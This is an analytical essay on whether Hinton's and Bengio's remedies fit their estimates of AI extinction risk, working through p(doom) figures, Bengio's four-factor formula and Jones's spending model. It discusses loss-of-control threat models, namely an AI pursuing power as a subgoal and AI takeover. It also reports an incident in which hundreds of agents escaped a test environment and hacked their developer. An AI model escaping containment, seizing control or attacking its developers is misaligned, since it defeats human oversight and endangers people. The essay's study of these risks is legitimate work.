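# Do Hinton's and Bengio's remedies match their estimates of AI catastrophe?

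## Who changed their minds, and why their remedies are questioned

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are two of the computer scientists whose research made today's artificial intelligence possible. Until 2023, both thought machines smarter than people were a long way off. That spring, each said publicly that he had misjudged how far off they were and that AI might end in catastrophe for humanity. Both have since estimated the risk, and the best-known estimate is Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction. Both have also proposed remedies, but critics question whether these are proportionate to their estimates.

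### Two founders of deep learning

Both men work on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A network learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, strengthening some connections and weakening others until its output improves. Hinton is best known for his part in backpropagation, which he and his colleagues popularised in 1986. This method works backwards through the layers from the error in the network's output, calculating how much each connection contributed and how to adjust it. Most AI researchers of the time preferred hand-written logical rules and thought neural networks hopeless. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, overtook the older methods only in the 2010s, once chips were powerful enough and datasets large enough.

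*Hinton, LeCun & Bengio Named 2018 ACM Turing Award Laureates* (Wan, 2019) credits Bengio with contributions including ways to model sequences, represent words as long lists of numbers, and direct a network's "attention" to the parts of its input that matter most. Attention led to the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and other large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text.

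Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. The Association for Computing Machinery gave them the award for breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing" (ACM SIGAI, *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, 2019). LeCun did not change his mind in 2023 and considers the risk of extinction close to zero. He has much the same technical background as the other two, so expertise alone does not settle how large the risk is.

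Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield of Princeton. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credited Hinton with a method that lets a network find properties in data on its own (*The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, 2024). The prize made his warnings better known, but it is not evidence for them, because the Academy was honouring much earlier work on machine learning.

### What changed in 2023

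Hinton had long believed that computer models were weaker than the brain and that the way to improve them was to make them more like it. In his last years at Google he designed learning methods that could run on brain-like hardware. They worked in small networks, but backpropagation on digital machines outperformed them as the networks grew, and he began to suspect that digital systems learn better. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton told a conference in May 2023 that models such as GPT-4 have far fewer connections than a human brain yet know about a thousand times as much as a person. He added that many copies of one model can run at the same time and share whatever any of them learns, whereas a physicist has to teach quantum mechanics slowly, in words. Hinton told MIT Technology Review, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023),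 that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

Bengio changed his mind more slowly. By the end of 2019 he had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about losing control of advanced AI. He understood the argument but continued his research. Bengio recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that human-level AI then seemed "decades to centuries" away. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he looked for mistakes and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more than its errors. GPT-4 was then visibly better at reasoning, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. He had also spent two years on a method that might close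 the remaining gap. He now estimated, with 90 percent confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. He told TIME that it was like learning you had been building a bomb.

These dates are less precise than they appear. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, another 2023 essay, gives the same 5 to 20 years as a 95 percent interval, but for superhuman rather than human-level intelligence. It puts his earlier expectation at 20 to 100 years. The two men's changes of mind are also not fully independent, because Bengio relies on Hinton's argument about digital hardware for the step from human-level to superhuman machines.

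Hinton and Bengio first changed their views of how capable AI would be and how soon. Neither reported a new finding that intelligent machines would turn against people, but older worries about control then became urgent. When Bengio read the research on AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

### The terms of the debate

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists, but a machine could be dangerous without reaching that level. Bengio points out that a virus has no intelligence but could still destroy humanity. An AI that could persuade people, write software and break into computers might do great harm even if it could not operate a robot.

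Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend or need. It is a separate problem from making the system capable, because a very capable system might understand what its owners want and still act otherwise, much as a company may understand the purpose of a tax law and still look for a loophole. Hinton's account of how this goes wrong begins with subgoals, the steps a system sets for itself to reach its assigned goal. More control over the world helps with almost any goal, so a capable system might seek control even if nobody asked it to.

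Loss of control is one of two broad routes to disaster. The other is misuse, in which people deliberately use a powerful system to cause harm, such as by designing a biological weapon or crippling a power grid. The distinction matters for policy because making a system perfectly obedient would not stop a malicious owner from misusing it.

The outcomes differ too. Extinction means everybody dies. In a takeover, AI systems hold power permanently and some people may survive. Hinton has suggested that machines might keep us for a while "to keep the power stations running". Lesser catastrophes leave humanity in charge but badly damaged, and Bengio uses "catastrophic" broadly enough to include severe harm to democracy and human rights.

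A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly final loss of human control. People in the field often call it p(doom). Bengio's FAQ offers a way of building a somewhat broader estimate of catastrophic outcomes from four judgements, all on the assumption that society makes no relevant change to its rules:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
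- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences will protect us.

Writing P(A) for the probability of A, and so on, the risk is

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle term is the chance that misuse or misalignment occurs, treating the two as independent. For illustration, if someone gives A 50 percent, B 50 percent, C 40 percent and D 60 percent, the middle term is 70 percent and the full product is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4, or 14 percent. None of these estimates is extreme, but the result is sensitive to them. Halving the first and last factors lowers it to 3.5 percent.

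The formula also helps in assessing remedies, meaning actions proposed to lower the risk, because each must change at least one of its terms. A halt to development would lower A, alignment research would lower C, and stronger defences would raise D. Bengio adds that reducing access to such systems a thousandfold would cut the total risk by almost as much. That is plausible if the danger comes from many users, each unlikely to cause a disaster, but restricting access does not help much if the leading developer loses control of its own system.

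### A priority without a measure

In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio were the first two signatories listed on a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The *Statement on AI Risk* said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to let experts see how many others shared that concern.

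The statement also won the support of three people whose companies were racing to build the technology, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Its comparison with nuclear war implies a very large effort, but the signatories committed themselves to no law, budget or limit. An open letter two months earlier, which Bengio had also signed, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

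### Two opposite complaints

Some critics think the remedies are too weak for the risks Hinton and Bengio estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who regards extinction as the near-certain result of building superintelligence, explained in TIME why he had refused to sign the pause letter. He wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the letter was "asking for too little to solve it". If a pause is too little, milder proposals such as more safety research or reporting rules are even less adequate. This criticism applies especially to Hinton, who said in the same month as the Statement that he had no simple solution to offer.

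Other critics think the estimates are too weak to support any remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. Insurers use the record of similar past events, but there is no record of anything like extinction by AI. Astronomers use a physical model to calculate the risk from asteroids, but there is no comparable model of technology and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a government owes people better reasons when it restricts their freedom or imposes costs on them.

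Some critics also worry that talk of extinction distracts from more immediate problems. Aidan Gomez, a co-inventor of the transformer and head of Cohere, in which Hinton has invested, told the Associated Press in 2023 that such talk was harming practical policy work. In the same report, published by Courthouse News as *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*, Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, objected that Hinton was skipping over discrimination and abuse that already hurt people. Bengio replies that one regulatory framework, built on human rights, can address both present and future harms.

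He answers the charge of unreliability with an example from the history of physics. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 percent. He had a scientist's caution about claiming too much, so he thought it best to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard was more worried about being caught unprepared, as a decision-maker would be, and thought the cautious thing was to assume it would happen and prepare. This is a good argument for acting on uncertain evidence, but it doesn't show how much to do, so it can't settle whether a remedy is proportionate.

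Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 10 percent chance of extinction over a few decades would obviously make the issue a top priority, but they deny that anyone has shown the chance to be 10 percent. The estimate and the proposed remedies therefore need to be examined separately. A remedy is worth its cost if its expected benefit is greater than that cost, however much risk remains. It is sufficient only if it would reduce the remaining risk to a level that its proposer calls acceptable. For example, a research programme that cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent might be worth far more than it cost, but nobody would board an aircraft with a 9 percent chance of crashing.

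### Why the question returned in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports the exchange, including Hubinger's qualification that he thought the risk from present models was low. Like Hinton three years earlier, Hubinger gave a high estimate of the risk without offering a solution.

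Coxon's post passed 150 million views, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). A senior Pentagon official dismissed the affair as a doom loop. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI* (International Business Times) reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected some of it might be "PR and marketing", since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. That suspicion fits Coxon poorly, because he left two months before his equity would have vested.

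Much of the shock came from the number itself. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, which set Hinton's estimate beside Hubinger's, observed that 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but almost nobody would board a plane at those odds. Politicians were considering proposals of very different scope, and a legislator could not choose between them based on a 10 percent estimate alone. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* noted that a bipartisan House bill would give Congress the authority to switch off AI models that threaten the public.

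To judge whether Hinton's and Bengio's remedies match their estimates, we first need to establish what the stated probabilities mean and how large a response they would justify. We can then apply that standard to research spending and regulation, Hinton's admission that he has no solution, Bengio's technical design, and the case for stopping AI development. Any remaining gap between the remedies and the estimates is relevant to what the two men really came to believe.

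## What the stated probabilities mean

Hinton and Bengio have given several catastrophe estimates since 2023, some for extinction and others for AI taking control. Some of the estimates cover ten years, some cover thirty, and several have no stated period. In 2024 Hinton gave two very different numbers in one answer, first his own estimate and then one that allowed for other people's opinions.

### Hinton's figures

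At first Hinton declined to give a number. In an interview that CBS published on 25 March 2023, Brook Silva-Braga asked him about the chance of AI "just wiping out humanity". Hinton laughed, said it was somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, and then called it "not inconceivable". Articles often quoted those two words without the context, which *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* (2023) supplies. Hinton added that people would try to prevent such an outcome if they were sensible, and that he worried about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible". He had just been talking about Vladimir Putin and autonomous weapons, so he may have been thinking of misuse as much as of machines escaping control.

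In a 2024 talk, Hinton said that he actually thought the risk was more than 50 percent, but that he did not say so because other people thought it was lower. He gave 10 to 20 percent as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know". The first figure is his personal estimate, based on his own reasons. The second is a pooled estimate, which he has moved towards the views of others he respects. News reports usually carry only the pooled estimate. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote only the 50 percent in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the companion website to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

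The pooled figure became famous after Hinton appeared on BBC Radio 4 on 26 December 2024. He gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within three decades, up from an earlier 10 percent, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*. When the BBC asked whether anything had changed since his earlier estimate, he answered "not really", according to Okezone's *Ilmuwan Penerima Nobel Beri Peringatan* (2024). Sajid Javid, a British politician on the same programme, then remarked that the number had gone up. But the earlier 10 percent was for a "catastrophic outcome", which need not mean extinction, so the two figures don't reliably show a trend.

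Four months later, Hinton used the same range for a different event, telling CBS there was a "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over" (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). He called this a "wild guess". He was more confident that the probability lay between 1 and 99 percent, and said nearly all experts could agree on that. LeCun disagrees and puts the risk close to zero.

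Hinton discussed the risk again several times in the autumn of 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. On BBC Newsnight, Victoria Derbyshire asked whether he believed there was a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. He replied that nobody knows how to estimate it but that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Both the figure and the ten-year period came from Derbyshire's question, which echoed Hubinger's post. The same month, he told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the risk of catastrophic harm was 10 to 20 percent. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that he described this as more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate.

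In Vienna on 23 October, Hinton objected to the label "doomer". News.at reports him as saying that deniers put the chance of extinction at zero and prophets of doom put it at 99 percent, while reasonable people like himself think it significant. He said his number was meant to convey a serious possibility. He also said that we will probably be fine if we do the right thing, a point he repeated to the Austrian newspaper Die Presse. According to Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt*, he gave humanity an 80 to 90 percent chance of survival, which is equivalent to his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction.

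| When and where | Figure | Outcome | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, CBS | None ("not inconceivable") | AI wipes out humanity | None stated | *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* |
| 2024, talk | Over 50% personal, 10–20% pooled | "Existential threat" | None stated | If Anyone Builds It (personal estimate only) |
| December 2024, BBC Radio 4 | 10–20% | Extinction | 30 years | Irish Examiner |
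| April 2025, CBS | 10–20% | AI takes control | None stated | Nolan |
| September 2026, BBC Newsnight | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | 10 years | NDTV Profit |
| September 2026, NDTV | 10–20% | Catastrophic harm | None stated | NDTV Profit |
| 2026, Die Presse | 80–90% | Humanity survives | None stated | Heute |

Hinton thus gives the same range for extinction, for a takeover and for catastrophic harm. He probably has one rough figure for disaster on the largest scale and describes the disaster differently from one interview to the next. Taken literally, the figures would mean that almost every AI catastrophe is a takeover and almost every takeover kills everyone.

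A person's p(doom) can depend heavily on which outcome it refers to. In 2023 Paul Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20 percent, and the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in the same period at 46 percent. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes both figures, and a reporter could truthfully have given either as his p(doom).

### Personal and pooled estimates

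Whether Hinton's real view is 50 percent or 10 to 20 percent depends on why he lowered the number. He may have lowered it out of intellectual modesty, because other researchers have seen much the same evidence, some of them think the risk is small, and he has no special reason to believe that they are the ones who are mistaken. In that case, the pooled estimate is what he believes, all things considered. Or he may still believe the higher figure and have been tactful in public. His words fit both readings. "I don't say that" sounds like a decision about what to tell people, but he also describes taking account of everybody's opinions, which sounds like a way of deciding what to think.

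Pooling also needs a method, and the method can matter more than the opinions. Suppose we combine Hinton's personal 50 percent, Bengio's 2023 figure of 20 percent and LeCun's near-zero, set here at 1 in 10,000. A simple average gives 23 percent. Many forecasters prefer to convert each probability into odds and take the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of the three odds multiplied together. The odds are 1, 0.25 and about 0.0001, and their geometric mean is about 0.029, which gives a pooled probability of 2.8 percent, about an eighth of the simple average. Hinton has not described any calculation, and his phrase "sort of 10 to 20%" suggests that he did not make one.

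The result also depends on whose opinions are included. Hinton's "everybody I know" is not a random sample, because his acquaintances include many of the people most worried about AI. Nor are their opinions independent. Bengio, for example, uses Hinton's argument about digital hardware. If Bengio raises his estimate because of Hinton, and Hinton then takes Bengio's view into account, Hinton is partly counting his own opinion twice.

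*If Anyone Builds It* cites a 2022 survey of 738 people who attended two leading machine-learning conferences, in which 48 percent thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. Hinton's pooled estimate is therefore respectable among specialists. But slightly more than half of the respondents gave a figure below 10 percent, so he remains more worried than the median respondent was then.

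### How Bengio reached 20 percent

Bengio gave his best-known figure in July 2023, when he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he had "got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". He uses "catastrophic" to include severe damage to democracy and human rights, so his estimate covers more than extinction and is not directly comparable to Hinton's December 2024 figure.

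Unlike Hinton, Bengio explained how he reached his estimate. He gave a 50 percent probability that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade. He thought it more than 50 percent likely that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. He put the chance of holding off such attacks at "maybe 50 per cent".

These are nearly the terms of the formula he had published three weeks earlier in his FAQ, with statement A for the arrival of the technology, B for deliberate misuse, C for dangerous misalignment and D for successful defence. Multiplying 50 percent by 50 percent by 50 percent gives only 12.5 percent. To reach 20 percent, the chance of misuse or misalignment has to be 80 percent. That is less pessimistic than it sounds, because either of them is enough. As an illustration, if B and C are each 55 percent, the chance that neither happens is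 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20 percent, which leaves about 80 percent for the chance that at least one does. The full sum is then

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20 percent.

Bengio did not give ABC separate values for B and C, so the 55 percent is only one way of reproducing his answer. The events also do not match exactly, because Statement A requires superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford, which is a stricter condition than human-level AI at any price. The ten years apply only to the arrival of the technology, and the calculation does not specify when the catastrophe would follow.

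In the FAQ, Bengio proposes that experts estimate the four probabilities themselves, and that we calculate the full product for each expert before averaging. Averaging each factor first gives a different result. Suppose one expert gives 90 percent to each of the three factors (that the technology arrives, that someone misuses it or it is misaligned, and that defences fail) and another gives 10 percent to each. Their products are 72.9 percent and 0.1 percent, which average 36.5 percent. If we average the factors first, each becomes 50 percent and the product is 12.5 percent. Bengio's procedure is correct if we do not know which expert is right, because pessimism about one step often goes with pessimism about the others. It also lets a few very worried experts account for nearly all of the result.

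His FAQ calculation assumes no relevant change in regulation. The 20 percent probably carries the same assumption, since the two calculations match so closely. If so, it measures the risk before anyone adopts the remedies he proposes.

### Converting to a yearly risk

A yearly rate makes it possible to compare estimates over different periods. If the total probability of catastrophe over T years is P, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is

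r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

A 10 percent risk over 30 years leaves a 0.9 chance of getting through the whole period. The chance of getting through any one year is the thirtieth root of 0.9, or about 0.9965, so the yearly risk is about 0.35 percent.

| Total risk | Yearly risk if spread over 30 years | Yearly risk if spread over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 0.74% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 6.7% |

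The bottom row shows what Hinton's personal estimate would imply. He gave no period for it, so either column might apply.

The period matters as much as the percentage. A 10 percent risk over ten years is a higher yearly risk than 20 percent over thirty. Hinton's estimates in the BBC interview of December 2024, which covered three decades, and the Newsnight interview of September 2026, which covered one, are compatible, so they do not show that he became more alarmed. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of extinction in the next decade, and an 11 percent chance in the following two decades if we survive that long, would put the total risk over thirty years at about 20 percent.

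A constant yearly risk is also an unrealistic simplification. Hinton worries most about machines more intelligent than people, which do not exist yet. News.at reports that in Vienna he called ten years a good estimate for their arrival, though he thought it could be sooner. If the risk over thirty years were 10 percent, but there were no risk in the first ten, the yearly risk in the last twenty would be 0.53 percent instead of 0.35. On the Newsnight figure, most of the 10 percent would fall in the last few years of the decade, and this year's risk might be very small.

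Some people have publicly disputed these estimates without accounting for the period they cover. Hubinger's estimate was 10 percent over the next decade. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, responded by putting the chance that AI destroys the world by 2030 at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world*. With a constant annual risk, Hubinger's estimate implies a little over 4 percent by the end of 2030, and with a rising risk it implies less. The two men still disagree, but by less than comparing 0 with 10 percent suggests.

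### Forecasts that already allow for a response

The most serious mistake in reading these numbers is to treat a forecast of what will happen as the risk if nobody does anything. A forecaster who expects governments to act will give a lower number than one who has the same view of the technology but expects them to do nothing. If q is the chance of a good response, the overall forecast is

P = q × (risk with a good response) + (1 − q) × (risk without one).

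Suppose Anna thinks the risk is 5 percent if governments respond well and 45 percent if they do not, and she gives them a 75 percent chance of responding well. Her forecast is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 45, or 15 percent. Ben also gives governments a 75 percent chance of responding well, but he thinks their response makes little difference. He puts the risk at 14 percent if they respond well and 18 percent if they do not, so his forecast is also 15 percent. If governments were certain to respond well, Anna's estimate would fall by ten percentage points and Ben's by one. Although they have the same p(doom), Anna has much more reason than Ben to campaign for regulation.

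In a footnote to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that someone may give a high p(doom) because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it can but won't. They worry that listeners who assume the world cannot will give up, and that the forecast will then help cause a preventable disaster.

Much of what Hinton has said suggests he is closer to Anna. His first public answer, in March 2023, was about whether the political system would allow people to be sensible. In the 2025 CBS interview that Nolan describes, Hinton said a takeover was more likely if the world continued to approach AI with a profit-driven mindset. He told Die Presse that the decisive question was whether people managed to develop AI safely. Someone with these views could give a high estimate largely because they doubt companies and governments, and would lower it if those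 institutions behaved better.

Hinton's remark in Vienna complicates this. If 10 to 20 percent means that we will probably be fine provided we do the right thing, it could be the risk that remains after a good response. The risk without a good response would then be higher, perhaps as high as his personal estimate, and even if his remedies succeeded completely, a one in ten chance of extinction would remain. If it is instead an overall forecast, as Anna's is, the risk after a good response would be lower than 10 percent. Hinton has not said which he means, but the overall forecast is the more natural reading because he gives the same range in interviews without attaching a condition.

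Bengio's FAQ is clearer on this point because its question is about the risk under the status quo. His 20 percent and Hinton's 10 to 20 percent are therefore even less comparable than they look. If Bengio expected some useful regulation, his overall forecast in 2023 would have been below 20 percent.

People who repeat these numbers often leave out the conditions. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) introduces five experts' answers with Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction within three decades, but does not mention what the estimate assumes about society's response. Three of the five answered that AI poses no existential risk.

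### LeCun's rejection of the estimates

LeCun rejects the figures because he disagrees with the account of AI behind them. He argues that superintelligent machines would have no intrinsic desire to preserve themselves, because people and animals got that drive from evolution, whereas engineers choose what a machine is for. He also thinks that present systems lack fundamental parts of intelligence, and that engineers will make more capable systems safe as they develop them.

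Hinton replies directly with his argument about subgoals, which is that a machine does not need a survival instinct if it can work out that it will fail at its task if it is switched off. Engineers may choose the task without foreseeing every step the system takes towards it. In an October 2026 interview with the Guardian, Hinton cited the July attack on Hugging Face, a machine-learning company, as something that used to belong to science fiction. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* recounts that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into the company. This supports Hinton on Bengio's statement C, because the agents did harmful things that their developers had not intended. It is much weaker evidence about D, because breaking into one company falls far short of defeating all of humanity's defences.

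Bengio concedes much of the argument that AI is too immature to worry about. He agrees that researchers are missing fundamental pieces and that solving one problem may reveal another. But billions of dollars are going into finding those pieces, and he does not see how anyone could rule out success within a few years. He says he used to think, as a sceptic might, that writing safety rules for AI was like writing them for aircraft before the Wright brothers flew. ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind by making him expect superhuman AI much sooner. He argues that AI was already well past the Wright brothers' stage, since ChatGPT had more than 100 million users.

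The four-part formula helps to show how much LeCun has to establish. The earlier illustrative values of 50 percent for A, 50 percent for B, 40 percent for C and 60 percent for D gave a risk of 14 percent. If LeCun is right about self-preservation and C falls to zero, the risk is still 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 percent, because people can misuse an obedient machine. To bring the risk close to zero, he must also show that superhuman AI is far off or that defences will hold. If he is right only about the timing and A falls to 1 percent, the risk is about 0.3 percent, but A covers only ten years, and much of the danger may come later.

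Bengio is puzzled that he and colleagues such as LeCun disagree so strongly, given that they are generally rational and have similar humanist values. In his essay on the psychology of AI researchers, he recommends more humility on all sides. That is good advice, but it counts against every confident estimate in this debate, including the high ones.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

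Narayanan and Kapoor object that the estimates rest on personal judgement that a sceptic has no reason to share. Unlike LeCun, they don't need to show that the risk is small.

Relying on forecasters who have done well on other questions does little to solve this problem, because a good record on common events reveals little about skill with rare ones. Suppose someone assigns a 1 percent probability to each of a hundred unrelated disasters, and none happens. The chance of seeing no disasters was 37 percent if 1 percent was right, and 90 percent if the true probability was ten times lower. The record fits both fairly well, so a hundred forecasts are not enough to show whether the forecaster was exaggerating tenfold. With human extinction there is only one case, and nobody could check the forecast after it happened.

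Huang makes a cruder version of the objection. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said of Hinton's estimate in October 2026, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton replied on CNN that Huang's confidence was misplaced, because nobody can accurately calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed. His reply is fair, because Huang's estimate of zero is also a probability and needs at least as much justification as 10 percent. Both men also question the other side's motives, which doesn't help establish the size of the risk. Hinton points out that Nvidia profits from rapid AI development, and Huang suspects people who warn of doom of seeking attention or political advantage.

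The reply does not work against Narayanan and Kapoor, because they offer no rival number. Hinton accepts most of their premise when he calls his estimate a wild guess, but he defends giving a number for a more modest purpose. He told the Guardian that nobody would get on a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing, and that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk". This is a reasonable way to get attention, since "significant" can mean almost anything and 10 percent at least rules out 1 in a million. But the bus example works only if we already believe the 10 percent. A passenger given only a guess would want to know the reasons for it before refusing to board.

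Bengio gives better reasons for taking the guess seriously. He recommends "agnostic prudence" because the possible loss is enormous and he and his colleagues had already failed to foresee how quickly AI would improve. His formula also lets a critic see which judgement to dispute, as LeCun's case shows, but it doesn't make the judgements more reliable. The result is still a guess, because the formula multiplies three guesses and a mistake in any of them carries through.

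Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that the estimates should not be treated as precise. A government could not determine from anything Hinton or Bengio has published whether the risk is 10 percent or 20, and Hinton's own figures run from 10 percent to more than 50. The objection is weaker against a policy that makes sense over a wide range of probabilities. A legislator can support a remedy that is justified at a 1 percent risk without deciding whether Hinton is right about 10. But if a remedy is justified only when the risk is at least 20 percent, the case for it depends on a number that Hinton, its best-known source, describes as a gut feeling.

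## How large a response a 10 to 20 percent risk would justify

An economist, a government and a safety engineer might each judge the right size of response differently. The economist asks how much money to spend on lowering the risk. The government may also ask whether the benefits of advanced AI make the risk worth taking. The engineer treats any risk above a set limit as unsafe, as with reactors and aircraft. A 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction justifies very large spending and is far above any normal safety limit. Whether it justifies not building the technology depends on what we expect from AI, especially on whether it would help us live much longer.

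### How much it makes sense to spend

Governments already put a price on safety. When an American agency decides whether a road barrier is worth building, it values each expected death prevented at about $10 million, a figure called the value of a statistical life. The figure measures what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of any particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

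The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this price to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the US economy produces per person in a year (about $85,000). If the danger comes within the next two decades, spreading the payment over those years gives roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. The pandemic response suggests that people will accept a large cost to avoid a risk well below Hinton's, though Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

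A payment of $100,000 would make sense only if it removed the whole risk. To allow for remedies that work less well, Jones uses the formula

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

- s is the share of GDP that goes on lowering the risk, so the left side compares spending on safety with what people have left to consume.
- Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests that it is at least 0.01, meaning that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its size.
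- Risk is the probability of extinction that remains to be reduced. His benchmark is 1 percent.
- Value of life is $10 million divided by a year's consumption per person, which is about $56,000. The answer is about 180.

The formula follows from the rule that we should keep spending until another dollar spent on safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. With these cautious values, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so it makes sense to spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

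Jones did not apply this to Hinton's estimates, but the arithmetic is simple.

| Risk of extinction | Effectiveness × risk × value of life | Share of GDP to spend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0018 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 15% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 26% |
| 50% (Hinton's personal estimate) | 0.90 | 47% |

For the United States, 15 percent of GDP is about $4.6 trillion a year.

The 0.01 in this calculation is a guess, so Jones also built a fuller model. It divides the risk into a part that spending can remove and a part that it cannot. In his main case, the risk is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and spending one year's GDP would lower the total risk to 0.75 percent. He also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves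 a risk of 0.67 percent.

The answer depends a lot on the assumptions. It falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if only a fifth of the risk can be removed. It rises to 29.5 percent if we also care about as many future people as are alive now. Because nobody knows the right values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with random ones, including risks anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs.

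Hinton would think these risks too low. In the Newsnight interview, he said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk of only 1 percent, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. When Jones allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average share rose to 20.7 percent of GDP. Solving his equation with the other values from his main case gives about 40 percent of GDP a year for a risk of exactly 10 percent, and about 46 percent for a risk of 20 percent. At the height of the Second World War, the United States spent roughly 40 percent of its GDP on the war.

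We shouldn't read these last figures as a budget, because the value of a statistical life is meant for small changes in risk and gives absurd results for large ones. By that measure, removing a 10 percent risk of death would be worth $1 million to each person, or nearly twelve years of GDP per head, which most people could never pay. The fuller model partly corrects for this, because giving up consumption hurts more when people have less left. If remedies work about as well as Jones assumes, Hinton's estimate still justifies spending on the scale of a major war.

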